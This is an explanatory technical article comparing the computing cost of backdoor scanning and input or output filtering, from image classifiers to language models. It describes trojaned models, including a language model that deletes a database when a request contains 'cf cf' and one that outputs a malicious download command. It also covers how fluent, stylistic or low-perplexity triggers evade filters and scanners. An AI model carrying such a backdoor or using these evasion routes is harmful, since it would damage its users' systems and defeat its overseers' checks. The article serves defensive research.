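# The computing cost of reverse-engineering backdoor triggers, from image classifiers to language models

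## Two ways to look for a backdoor, and what determines their cost

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine-learning model and that appears only when an input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a pattern of pixels, a word, a phrase or a style of writing. The output the attacker wants is called the target. It is a category label in a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, and a sequence of words in a model that generates text. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Wang, Yao and colleagues include this condition in their definition in *Neural Cleanse*, which says that the unexpected behaviour occurs if and only if someone adds the trigger to an input.

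Backdoors are a practical worry because training a model is expensive, so many users pay a contractor to do it or download a finished model, and they rarely see the training data. They can measure the model's accuracy on samples they have kept back, but those samples contain no trigger, so a backdoored model passes. In 2020 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme on the problem called TrojAI. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify the backdoored ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. In trigger inversion, the defender reconstructs a possible trigger by optimization, adjusting a change to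 the input until the model gives a chosen target. The report also calls the method computationally intensive. The amount of computation depends heavily on what kind of output the model produces.

### A stop sign and a deleted database

The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They pasted a small yellow square onto some training images of American stop signs, relabelled those images as speed-limit signs, and trained a traffic-sign classifier on the altered data. The network then classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data, a gap that few buyers would notice. Gu and colleagues also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign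 with 95% confidence. The trigger is the yellow square and the target is the label "speed limit".

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes a language model that manages a news database. When a user asks for a summary of the day's news, the model issues a command that reads from the database. If the request ends with the meaningless string "cf cf", the model issues a command that deletes the contents. The trigger is again small and easy to add, but the target is now a piece of text several tokens long. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An attacker had only three labels to choose from in the traffic-sign network, but can choose any string that a language model's vocabulary, the fixed set of tokens it uses, allows.

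### Checking the model or checking the input

A defender can examine the whole model for a backdoor before using it (a scan), or check each input for a trigger while the model is in use (an input filter). Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, distinguish the two and point out that an input filter works only when malicious inputs turn up, whereas a scan needs none.

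A scan requires a few clean samples and some access to the model. Most scanners that rely on optimization need the model's weights, the numbers set during training, because they calculate how the output responds to small changes in the input. BAIT, the scanner described in the paper of the same name by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, needs only the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token. The K-Arm setting provides fewer than 20 clean images per class, and BAIT uses 20 clean prompts by default. The defender has no example of the trigger and no hint of the target. Most of the computation in scanning is needed because the target is unknown.

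An input filter can require less. A perplexity filter, for example, uses a separate scoring model to measure how unlikely the arriving text looks, so it doesn't need to run the suspect model. Other filters do run the suspect model. Reese and colleagues describe one for images that compares the model's usual confidence with its average confidence over five runs with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The assumption is that dropout changes the confidence less when a trigger is present. This filter needs six runs of the model for each input.

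A positive scan lets a buyer reject the model before anyone depends on it. If the scan used trigger inversion, the buyer can also inspect the reconstructed trigger. A filter checks one input at a time, and the backdoor stays in the model regardless of the result.

Two formulas describe what these checks cost:

Scan cost = number of candidates × optimization steps per candidate × cost per step

Filter cost = number of inputs × forward passes per input

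A candidate is one possible target, or one pair of victim class and target, that a scanner has to test. For each candidate, the scanner starts with an arbitrary change to the input, applies it to the clean samples, measures how far the model's outputs are from the candidate target, and adjusts the change to bring them closer. One round of this is an optimization step. If a very small change pushes nearly all the samples to the target, that suggests a backdoor. The formula uses the same number of steps for every candidate. A scanner that abandons unpromising candidates early needs less computation, but it still has to start with a list of candidates.

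### Why a step costs about three forward passes

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. Most of a language model's computation happens in linear layers, where each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a layer with W weights takes 2W arithmetic operations per token. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, gives this count and a similar one for the backward pass, which computes gradients. A gradient measures how much the error in the output would change if a given number in the model changed slightly. The backward pass runs from the output towards the input, and in each layer it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, which is used to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4W operations. The two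 passes together take 6W, the equivalent of three forward passes.

Other compute estimates use the same ratio. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, therefore multiplies the forward pass's compute by three to include the backward pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the ratio of backward to forward compute in deep networks is usually close to 2:1 but can range from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on layer type, network depth and the number of samples the network processes together.

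These counts are for training, which changes the weights. A scanner adjusts only the trigger, so it doesn't need the weight gradients, and software that skips them could reduce the compute for a step to about two forward passes. Three is therefore a somewhat high estimate, but the choice hardly matters for comparisons between scans, because it changes the compute for every scan by the same proportion, however many candidates the scan tests.

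The computation per step also grows with the number of clean samples. A trigger has to work on many different inputs, so each step runs the model on a batch of them. With 20 samples, a step takes as much computation as 60 forward passes on single inputs. Reese and colleagues report tests of BAIT in which the rival optimization methods each ran for 1,000 steps. With 20 samples per step, that would be equivalent to 60,000 forward passes for one candidate.

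### Counting the candidates

Suppose a classifier has N classes. A universal backdoor has a trigger that works on inputs of every class, so the scanner needs one candidate for each possible target label, or N in total. A label-specific backdoor has a trigger that works only on inputs of one victim class, so the scanner needs a candidate for each pair of victim and target classes, or N(N − 1) in total. For the ten handwritten digits, that is 90 candidates, and Gu and colleagues built all 90 of these backdoors.

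A scan for universal backdoors covers every target, but it can miss a backdoor that works on only one source class. The scan searches for one change that moves images of all classes to the target, and an attacker can train the model to ignore the trigger on every class but one. The TrojAI organisers did this by adding the trigger to images of the other classes and leaving their labels correct. A scanner that covers both kinds of backdoor, as K-Arm does, begins with N + N(N − 1) = N² candidates, or 100 for the ten digits.

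For generative models, a much larger number replaces N. If the target is a single output token, every token in the vocabulary is a candidate, so the count is the vocabulary size, |V|. If the target is a sequence of m tokens, each position can hold any token, so the count is |V|^m. Shen, Cheng and colleagues give the example of a short propaganda slogan as the target in LLaMA2-7B, a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and put the search space at up to 32,000^7. The table lists the four cases, with forward passes calculated at 60,000 per candidate.

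| What the scan looks for | Number of candidates | Worked example | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal backdoor in a classifier | N | N = 10: 10 | 600,000 |
| Label-specific backdoor in a classifier | N(N − 1) | N = 10: 90 | 5.4 million |
| Single output token | \|V\| | \|V\| = 32,000, m = 1: 32,000 | 1.9 billion |
| Sequence of m output tokens | \|V\|^m | \|V\| = 32,000, m = 7: about 3.4 × 10^31 | about 2 × 10^36 |

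At 1,000 forward passes per second, the scan for a universal backdoor would take ten minutes and the label-specific one an hour and a half. The single-token scan would take 22 days at that rate, and longer in practice, because a language model runs far more slowly than a digit classifier. The scan over seven-token sequences would take more than 10^25 years, which is too long for faster steps or more hardware to make it feasible.

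The counts in the rows also grow at different rates. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the universal count by 10 and the label-specific count by 110. Going from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens to one of 256,000 multiplies the single-token count by 8 and the seven-token count by 8^7, or about two million. The defender does not know the length m either, but including all the shorter sequences adds less than a hundredth of one percent to the count for length seven.

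The count |V|^m is an upper limit, since most sequences of seven tokens are gibberish that few attackers would want a model to produce. But there is no obvious way to rule out sequences in advance, because a harmful target can be a shell command or a web address as easily as an English sentence. Some backdoors have no fixed target sequence. In later TrojAI rounds, the organisers trained models that, when the trigger was present, answered the user's question correctly and then moved on to an advertisement for a fictional product. Reese and colleagues report that these models composed new advertisements to suit the question. The target is then a kind of text, which a count of token sequences does not describe well.

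### Where input size and output size enter

A handwritten digit in the usual format is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, each with 256 possible shades of grey, so there are 256^784 possible images, far more than the seven-token sequences in the table. Scanners can still handle digit classifiers in minutes because they don't test the possible triggers one at a time. A single backward pass gives the direction in which to change all 784 pixels at once, and the optimizer follows it. Input size therefore affects the number of steps and the computation each one takes, but not the number of candidates. Text makes the search harder because a token cannot change by a small amount as a pixel can, but this also affects only the steps.

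A larger output space increases the computation by adding candidate targets. The scanner has to fix a target before it can measure how far the model is from producing it, so with no hint about the target it must in principle repeat the whole optimization for each one. Explanations of why language models are hard to scan do not always separate this effect from that of input size. Reese and colleagues say traditional detection is infeasible on large language models because of the number of possible text inputs and the subtlety of newer attacks. Shen, Cheng and colleagues put more weight on the output space. The formula supports them on enumeration, since even a scanner that could invert a trigger in a single step would still have 3.4 × 10^31 targets to check.

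A larger vocabulary also increases the computation in each pass, though this effect is much smaller. The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. According to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), this takes 2h|V| operations per token in the forward pass, where h is the width of the model's internal representation and |V| is the vocabulary size. Each main layer takes roughly 24h² when the text is short. In a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, computing scores for 32,000 tokens adds about 2% to the work of the main layers, and computing them for 256,000 tokens adds about 16%. The same increase in vocabulary makes a scan for single-token targets take eight times as long, because there are eight times as many candidates.

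The filter formula has no term for candidates. A perplexity filter measures how unlikely the incoming text is, regardless of what the attacker wanted the model to say. Longer inputs increase the computation in each forward pass, and a larger vocabulary adds the few percent just described if the scoring model is a language model of that size. The total computation depends mainly on the number of inputs. Running a million inputs through the dropout filter takes six million forward passes, slightly more than the label-specific scan of the digit classifier, and the next million inputs take another six million.

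## Perplexity scoring: a few forward passes per input

A string such as "cf cf" looks out of place in an ordinary request, and a language model can measure how far out of place it is. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token. For a text of t tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the formula

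PPL = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

where the sum runs over all t tokens, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that a scoring model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. Multiplying the t probabilities together and raising the product to the power −1/t gives the same number. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. One forward pass is enough to calculate it, because a language model produces these probabilities for every position in the text at once.

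The table compares the sentence "I really love this movie" with and without "cf" after the third word. The probabilities are invented round numbers, and each word counts as one token.

| Word | Probability without "cf" | Probability with "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| really | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| love | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cf | | 0.00001 |
| this | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| movie | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Product | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
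| Perplexity | 18 | 112 |

Most of the increase comes from "cf" itself. The next word also becomes less likely, because "cf" interrupts the phrase. Real values for very short sentences can be much higher. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives perplexities from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model: 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The one-letter typo raises the perplexity nearly eightfold, so ordinary typos could cause false alarms.

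### ONION: one pass for every word

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, built a defence for text classifiers on this effect. It first scores the whole sentence with GPT-2 and gets a perplexity p₀. Then it deletes the first word, scores what is left, puts the word back, deletes the second word, and so on to the end. The suspicion score of word i is

fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity of the sentence without that word. ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the remaining text to the classifier. The defender sets the threshold on clean sentences, as low as possible without hurting the classifier's accuracy.

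In the example, deleting "cf" lowers the perplexity from 112 to 18, so its suspicion score is 94. If "love" has a probability of 0.02 directly after "I", deleting "really" raises the perplexity to about 182, because the very unlikely "cf" now has a weight of one fifth in the average instead of one sixth. The score of "really" is therefore about −70, and the word stays.

A sentence of n words needs n + 1 forward passes, so a 20-word sentence needs 21. The total computation grows faster than the number of passes because each pass also processes more words. The scoring model processes n words once and n − 1 words n times, for a total of n² words. That is 400 for the 20-word sentence and about 52,000 for a 228-word film review. Qi and colleagues also tried two search algorithms to find the best combination of words to delete, but these took longer and did not work better overall.

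Averaged across several attacks, models and datasets, ONION lowered the attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs that produce the target) by 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. When the language model BERT classified film reviews with rare words as triggers, the success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Qi and colleagues found that the attack worked on all 222 inputs where ONION missed the trigger and on 18% of the 690 where it removed a trigger word, so missed triggers accounted for most of the remaining successes. ONION also deleted harmless words, such as "screen" in a review where it removed the trigger "mn". Clean sentences lost about 0.6 words on average, though 71% lost none.

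Perplexity is an average, so an inserted word changes it less in a long text. If the example sentence were part of a 230-word text that was equally predictable throughout, inserting "cf" would raise the perplexity of the whole only from 18.2 to 19.1. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that ONION lowered attack success by 45 points on short film reviews and by 69 on news items. It lowered attack success by only 0.14 points on reviews averaging 228 words, which also require the most computation.

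### Scoring the whole prompt once

A filter that needs less compute scores the text once and raises an alarm if the perplexity is above a threshold. The best-known versions date from 2023 and were designed for a different attack, in which a recently published optimization method finds near-gibberish strings that make a chatbot comply with a harmful request when a user adds them to it. Like "cf", these strings are unlikely text.

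Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with such strings and compared their GPT-2 perplexities with those of nearly 175,000 ordinary prompts. Almost 90% of the attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, and every relevant one was above 200. Some ordinary prompts scored far higher, including very short phrases, program code, mathematics and non-English text. The best single threshold was about 1,000, which even the four-word sentence with the typing error would exceed. Its F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first, was 87.2%. A small classifier that used both perplexity and prompt length reached 94.2%, because the harmless outliers were mostly short and the attacks were long. The classifier missed all 23 attacks in the test set that people had written in normal prose.

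Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, added a windowed filter, which cuts the prompt into pieces of ten tokens and flags it if any piece has a high perplexity. A long harmless text can then no longer hide a short burst of gibberish by lowering the average. The filter needs no further passes, because the single pass gives a probability for each token. Both the whole-prompt and the windowed filter caught nearly all of the optimized strings on five chat models of six or seven billion weights. They also flagged harmless instructions, 6% of them for the whole-prompt filter and 9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues consider it untenable to reject one in ten ordinary requests, and suggest sending flagged prompts on to other defences.

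They also tested an attacker who knows about the filter and optimizes the string for low perplexity. At one setting, nearly all such strings passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. Optimizing for even lower perplexity made the strings useless as attacks. That result depends on the attacker having to find a string that an existing model responds to. Someone who plants a backdoor can pick any phrase and train the model to respond to it.

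More recent evidence also indicates that perplexity is good at finding gibberish. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) tests strings that a model's owner can use to recognise a stolen copy. Whoever runs the copy can use a perplexity filter to refuse these queries and avoid detection. Perplexity scores from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, separated 128 optimized strings from real user queries almost perfectly.

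### Measured running times

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, measured a perplexity filter in front of LLaMA-2-13B on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor. For a 2,048-token input, the filter took 42 milliseconds and the model itself took 310 milliseconds, so the filter added 13.5% to the processing time. The filter's time grows in proportion to input length, while the model's grows somewhat faster, so the filter's share shrinks as inputs get longer.

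A single pass would still be quick with a larger scoring model. *HARISSA* (2026) reports timings for one pass over a medical exam question on an Nvidia A40, a slower processor. The pass took 44 milliseconds with a Qwen 3.5 model of two billion weights and 223 milliseconds with one of 27 billion. Model size matters more for ONION, because at those speeds 21 passes run one after another would take 0.9 seconds with the smaller model and 4.7 seconds with the larger. ONION usually uses a much smaller scoring model than either, with 117 million weights according to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022).

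Li and colleagues timed ONION with GPT-2, also on an A40. It took 0.99 seconds per input for sentences of about 19 words and 1.98 seconds for reviews of about 228 words, or 49 milliseconds per pass for the sentences and 9 for the reviews. A pass over a longer text cannot take less time, so the processor was probably handling many of the shortened reviews together. Short inputs are well suited to such batching. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) estimates that, for a language model with 32 layers, a pass takes about the same time for any prompt shorter than roughly 100 tokens. Above that, the time grows in proportion to length up to about 30,000 tokens, and then with the square of the length. Twenty-one passes over a short sentence can therefore take 21 times as long as one if the software runs them separately, but far less if it runs them as a batch.

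A comparison in *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) shows how much software affects the running time. Llama-3.1-8B, the suspect model, answered short questions about everyday social situations, and GPT-2 did the scoring. An answer took 5.42 seconds without any defence, 7.33 with a whole-text perplexity check and 10.94 with ONION. The single check therefore added 1.91 seconds, about 45 times as much as in Maloyan's measurement, even though the text was much shorter. Little of this time can be arithmetic. At two operations per weight and token, the 117-million-weight GPT-2 needs about 23 billion operations for 100 tokens, which a modern graphics processor does in a few milliseconds. The rest must be overhead of some kind. The ONION figure may also include a second answer from the suspect model, because success was judged by whether the answer changed after ONION cleaned the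 question.

### Why the target does not affect the cost

Perplexity depends only on the input's tokens and the scoring model, so neither the number of labels nor the target changes the number of passes. Qi and colleagues ran ONION the same way on film reviews with two labels and news items with four, and a 20-word sentence took 21 passes in both cases. It would also take 21 passes if ONION were screening inputs to a chatbot whose hidden target was a shell command. The defender uses labels only to set ONION's threshold, which requires running the classifier once on some clean sentences.

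A scanner needs a target because it has to construct the trigger, whereas a filter receives the trigger in the attacker's input and only has to measure how unusual the text is.

The suspect model's vocabulary usually doesn't matter either, since GPT-2 or another separate model does the scoring. The filter that Jain and colleagues tested is an exception, because it uses the protected model to score its own prompts. This saves a pass, as the model has to process the prompt anyway, but it is less suitable when a backdoor is suspected. The trigger may have appeared many times in the model's training data, so the model could give it a lower perplexity than a clean model would.

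### Triggers that read like ordinary text

Attackers don't have to use odd-looking triggers. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that inserts the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. ONION lowered the attack's success rate against BERT by only 24 points, compared with 62 for rare-word triggers. Deleting one word from a fluent sentence lowers perplexity only slightly, and the remaining words still act as the trigger.

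Other attacks rewrite the input instead of inserting anything into it. One uses a particular grammatical structure, such as opening with a subordinate clause, and another uses the style of the Bible or of Shakespeare. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) and *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) both list this as the main weakness of ONION. Wang and colleagues measured it in their comparison, and the table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on general chat requests, where the target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. The last column is for ConfGuard, which monitors the model's output and leaves the input alone. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered inputs detected, followed by the percentage of clean inputs flagged by mistake.

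| Trigger | Whole-text perplexity | ONION | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 52 / 35 | 54 / 0 | 99 / 5 |
| Sentence structure | 63 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 99 / 5 |
| Style of the Bible | 43 / 17 | 8 / 2 | 100 / 5 |
| Style of Shakespeare | 58 / 14 | 9 / 4 | 100 / 6 |
| Style of poetry | 56 / 5 | 20 / 7 | 99 / 4 |

ONION detects about half of the rare words and very little else. More surprisingly, the whole-text check in the first column catches over half of the inputs with a structural trigger at a low rate of false alarms. A program had rewritten these inputs to fit the structure, and clumsy rewriting may have raised their perplexity. A careful attacker could write more natural sentences, so the result is weak evidence that perplexity can detect the structure itself.

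These results probably also somewhat understate how well perplexity scoring can work. The whole-text check flagged inputs that scored more than three standard deviations above the mean of clean reference texts. On the questions about social situations, it flagged 53% of clean inputs on average. At most a tenth of any set of numbers can lie more than three standard deviations above the set's mean, so the reference texts must have been quite different from the questions. A defender with better reference texts would get fewer false alarms. For ONION, Wang and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 5, whereas Qi and colleagues tuned theirs for each task.

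Tuning would not help when the trigger is a common word. Wang and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is the name "Trump" and the target is a slanted statement about him. The attacker never has to send an input, because ordinary users activate the backdoor when they ask about him. Their questions have normal perplexities.

A filter also gives the defender no information about the model until a triggered input arrives. The operator of the news database could score every request for a year without an alarm, and the next request could still trigger the command to delete the contents. There may have been no alarms because the model is clean, because nobody has used the trigger yet, or because someone has used a fluent trigger that the filter missed. Since every request must be scored, a busy service could also end up using more compute on filtering than on a scan.

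### Monitoring the output: sequence lock

ConfGuard avoids the problem of fluent triggers by ignoring the input. It relies on an effect that Wang and colleagues call sequence lock, in which a backdoored model produces its target with extremely high confidence at every token. They attribute this to repetition in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of a training set of 10,000 examples and trains for three rounds, training repeats the target 3,000 times and each clean example only three times, so the model memorizes the target. A normal answer also contains many tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, but its confidence eventually drops at a point where several continuations are plausible.

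At each output token, ConfGuard checks whether the most likely token has a probability above 0.99. If this happens ten times in a row, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a backdoor. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the method needs no extra forward pass or scoring model. The average time per answer rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, and memory use stayed the same. Users of a model behind a commercial API can also run the check if the provider reveals the top token's probability.

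With Llama-3.1-8B, the average detection rate was between 97% and 99.4% on three datasets, with false alarms on 1.7% to 7.8% of clean inputs. The kind of trigger made little difference. False alarms were more frequent for some other models. They averaged 18.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of common-sense questions, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included similar questions. In the longer version of the paper, also titled *ConfGuard* (2025), the highest false-alarm rate is 60%, for the same model and questions with a rare-word trigger and a web address as the target. The longer version also tests perplexity as the measure inside the ten-token window, which detected about as many backdoors but gave more false alarms, for example 11.3% instead of 5.3% on chat requests. Perplexity averages over the ten tokens, so it can hide a single uncertain token, which is the best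 sign of a normal answer.

A large output space gives a scanner more candidates to search, but it helps ConfGuard detect backdoors. A classifier gives a single label, often with high confidence whether or not there is a backdoor, so its confidence is weak evidence. A language model makes a new choice at every token, and ten near-certain choices in a row are unusual. The check takes the same amount of computation whatever the target is, because ConfGuard counts near-certain tokens without comparing the output with any particular text.

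The method assumes a target that is long and always the same. A target of four or five tokens would not fill the window by itself. The TrojAI models that composed a new advertisement for each question would probably escape detection too, because they had no fixed text to memorize. On the common-sense questions, detection came close to 100% only when about 15% of the training data was poisoned. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) reports a further difficulty with agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools and a memory. The attacker's target tokens were only slightly more probable than other tokens, and not consistently, even when the backdoor controlled what the agent did.

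## One optimization per label: Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019) scans image classifiers for backdoors by running a separate optimization for every label. According to *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), most later scanners that use trigger inversion, including K-Arm, build on this optimization.

Neural Cleanse treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's target label. Making a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign takes a large change to the images, but a small yellow square is enough if the classifier has a backdoor. The smallest change that sends all images to the target label can't be larger than the trigger, which attackers keep small so that nobody notices it. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change for each label and checks whether one label needs a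 far smaller change than the others.

### The mask, the pattern and the loss

A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel of the image. The mask m gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly the pattern covers the original. At each pixel, the altered image x′ is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. The mask for an attacker's sticker contains only zeros and ones. The scanner also allows values in between, because a gradient-based optimizer needs to adjust the mask in small steps.

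For an assumed target label yₜ, the optimizer looks for the mask and pattern that minimize

loss = ℓ(yₜ, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image, and ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target. It is about 4.6 when that probability is 1% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The second term, |m|, is the L1 norm of the mask, which is the sum of all its values. An opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. Without this term, the optimizer could paint a picture of the target class over the whole image.

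The weight λ balances the two terms, and no single value suits every label. The code for this part of the method, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts with λ at zero, so the optimizer first finds any trigger that works. Once the model has classified at least 99% of the images as the target label for ten rounds in a row, the program sets λ to a positive value. It then multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten successful rounds in a row and divides it by about 1.8 after ten unsuccessful ones. The mask shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, grows a little, and shrinks again.

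The program keeps the smallest mask that reached 99%. It stops early if λ has gone both up and down and twenty rounds in a row have each shrunk the best mask by no more than 1%. A label therefore takes at least about thirty rounds. Each round consists of one or more batches of 32 images, and each batch is one optimization step, equivalent to 96 forward passes (three per image). The result is one number, the norm of the best mask for that label. The program then resets the optimizer and starts on the next label.

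### Why one small trigger is not enough

A classifier with N labels gives N norms, and Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small one among them. It first takes the median of the norms, then the distance of each norm from that median. The median of these distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the norms follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a label if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median.

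Suppose the norms for ten labels are 12, 55, 60, 62, 66, 70, 74, 78, 85 and 90. The median is 68 and the MAD is 9. The first label is 56 below the median, so its index is 56 / 13.3, or 4.2, and the scanner flags it. The second label's index is only 1.0. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the first label would score only about 2.5, because its low norm reduces the mean and increases the standard deviation.

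After testing only the first label, a scanner would have a working trigger with a norm of 12 but no way to determine whether that is small. A working trigger is not evidence of a backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse can find a highly successful trigger for any class, even one without a backdoor. For the class "airplane" in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the reconstructed trigger looked like an airplane. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that triggers for CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, worked on more than 99% of images for both clean and backdoored classes.

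A fixed limit on the norm would not solve this. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the reconstructed triggers of backdoored labels had norms from 12, for handwritten digits, to 574, for a face-recognition model. Much of that range comes from differences in image size, which dividing by the number of pixels would remove. But the size of a clean label's mask also depends on how different the classes look. Neural Cleanse could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in a model that recognises 1,283 people, but only up to 18% in the digit model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the number of labels, which also makes the scan slower. They argue that with more labels, it takes a larger change to make the model assign every image to a clean label, so a backdoored label stands out more.

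The test does not work with very few labels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that a classifier with two labels always gets an index of 0.67. The median of two norms is halfway between them, so both norms are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. The ratio of the distance to the MAD is therefore always 1, and dividing it by 1.4826 gives 0.67. So Neural Cleanse would pass a two-label model even with norms of 12 and 7,000.

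With three labels, the index can exceed 2, but the result depends on a single gap between two clean labels. Norms of 12, 50 and 70 give the smallest an index of 1.3, so the scanner misses it. Norms of 55, 66 and 69 give the smallest an index of 2.5, a false alarm that occurs only because the two larger norms happen to be close.

The index also requires most labels to be clean. When Wang and colleagues put separate backdoors on more than 8 of the 43 labels of a traffic-sign model, the index became unreliable because the backdoored labels shifted the median and the MAD. The backdoored labels still all had smaller masks than the clean ones, so a person looking at the full list could have noticed them.

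A sample of clean labels would be enough to estimate the median and the MAD, but the scanner still has to check every label, at least briefly, because any label it skips could be the target.

### How well the test works

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers and a clean version of each. The label with the smallest reconstructed trigger had an anomaly index above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. In the four models where the original trigger was a white square, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right place and was somewhat smaller. In the digit classifier, for example, its size was 12 instead of 16. In the other two, both face models, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons. The reconstructed triggers for these models appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different from the originals, and were less than a sixth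 of their size, but they activated the backdoor just as well.

The reconstructed trigger can also help repair the model. Wang and colleagues took a sample of training images, added the trigger to a fifth of them, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the sample once. This reduced the attacker's trigger from working on at least 97% of images to working on less than 7%. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Training on clean images alone left the four white-square backdoors working on more than 93% of images, so those repairs depended on the reconstructed trigger.

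Later tests gave worse results. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, ran Neural Cleanse on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. It detected 47% of the backdoored ones and flagged 15% of the clean ones. Many of the attacks warp or tint the whole image, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch. Qiu and colleagues kept to small patches but used larger, mostly much deeper networks. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of four architectures on two datasets, and Neural Cleanse told the two apart in only one of the eight pairs. *SecurityNet* (2023) applied Neural Cleanse to publicly available models and flagged 21% of those trained on CIFAR-10. It seems unlikely that so many contain a deliberate backdoor.

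### Running times

Neural Cleanse took an average of 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, to scan the model that recognises 1,283 people from the YouTube Face dataset, using an Nvidia Titan X graphics processor. Wang and colleagues say a full scan of the larger face models, which have 2,622 labels, could take up to 17 days. The number of labels only doubles, but 17 days is about 560 seconds per label, 38 times as long as for the YouTube model. Each optimization takes longer on the larger models, which have 16 layers instead of 8 and use images with 19 times as many pixels.

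| Model | Labels | Processor | Full scan | Per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube faces (Wang and colleagues) | 1,283 | Titan X | 5.2 hours | 14.6 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (Yu and colleagues) | 10 | RTX 3090 | 3.8 minutes | 23 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, several networks (Yu and colleagues) | 10 | RTX 3090 | 6.3 minutes | 38 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (*SecurityNet*) | 10 | DGX-A100 server | 13.4 minutes | 80 seconds |
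| Larger face models (Wang and colleagues) | 2,622 | not stated separately | up to 17 days | up to 560 seconds |

The newer processors in the table are much faster than a Titan X, yet the scans on them took longer per label. These times can't be used to compare hardware, because the networks differ and the number of images and rounds may differ too. They show that 14.6 seconds per label is at the low end.

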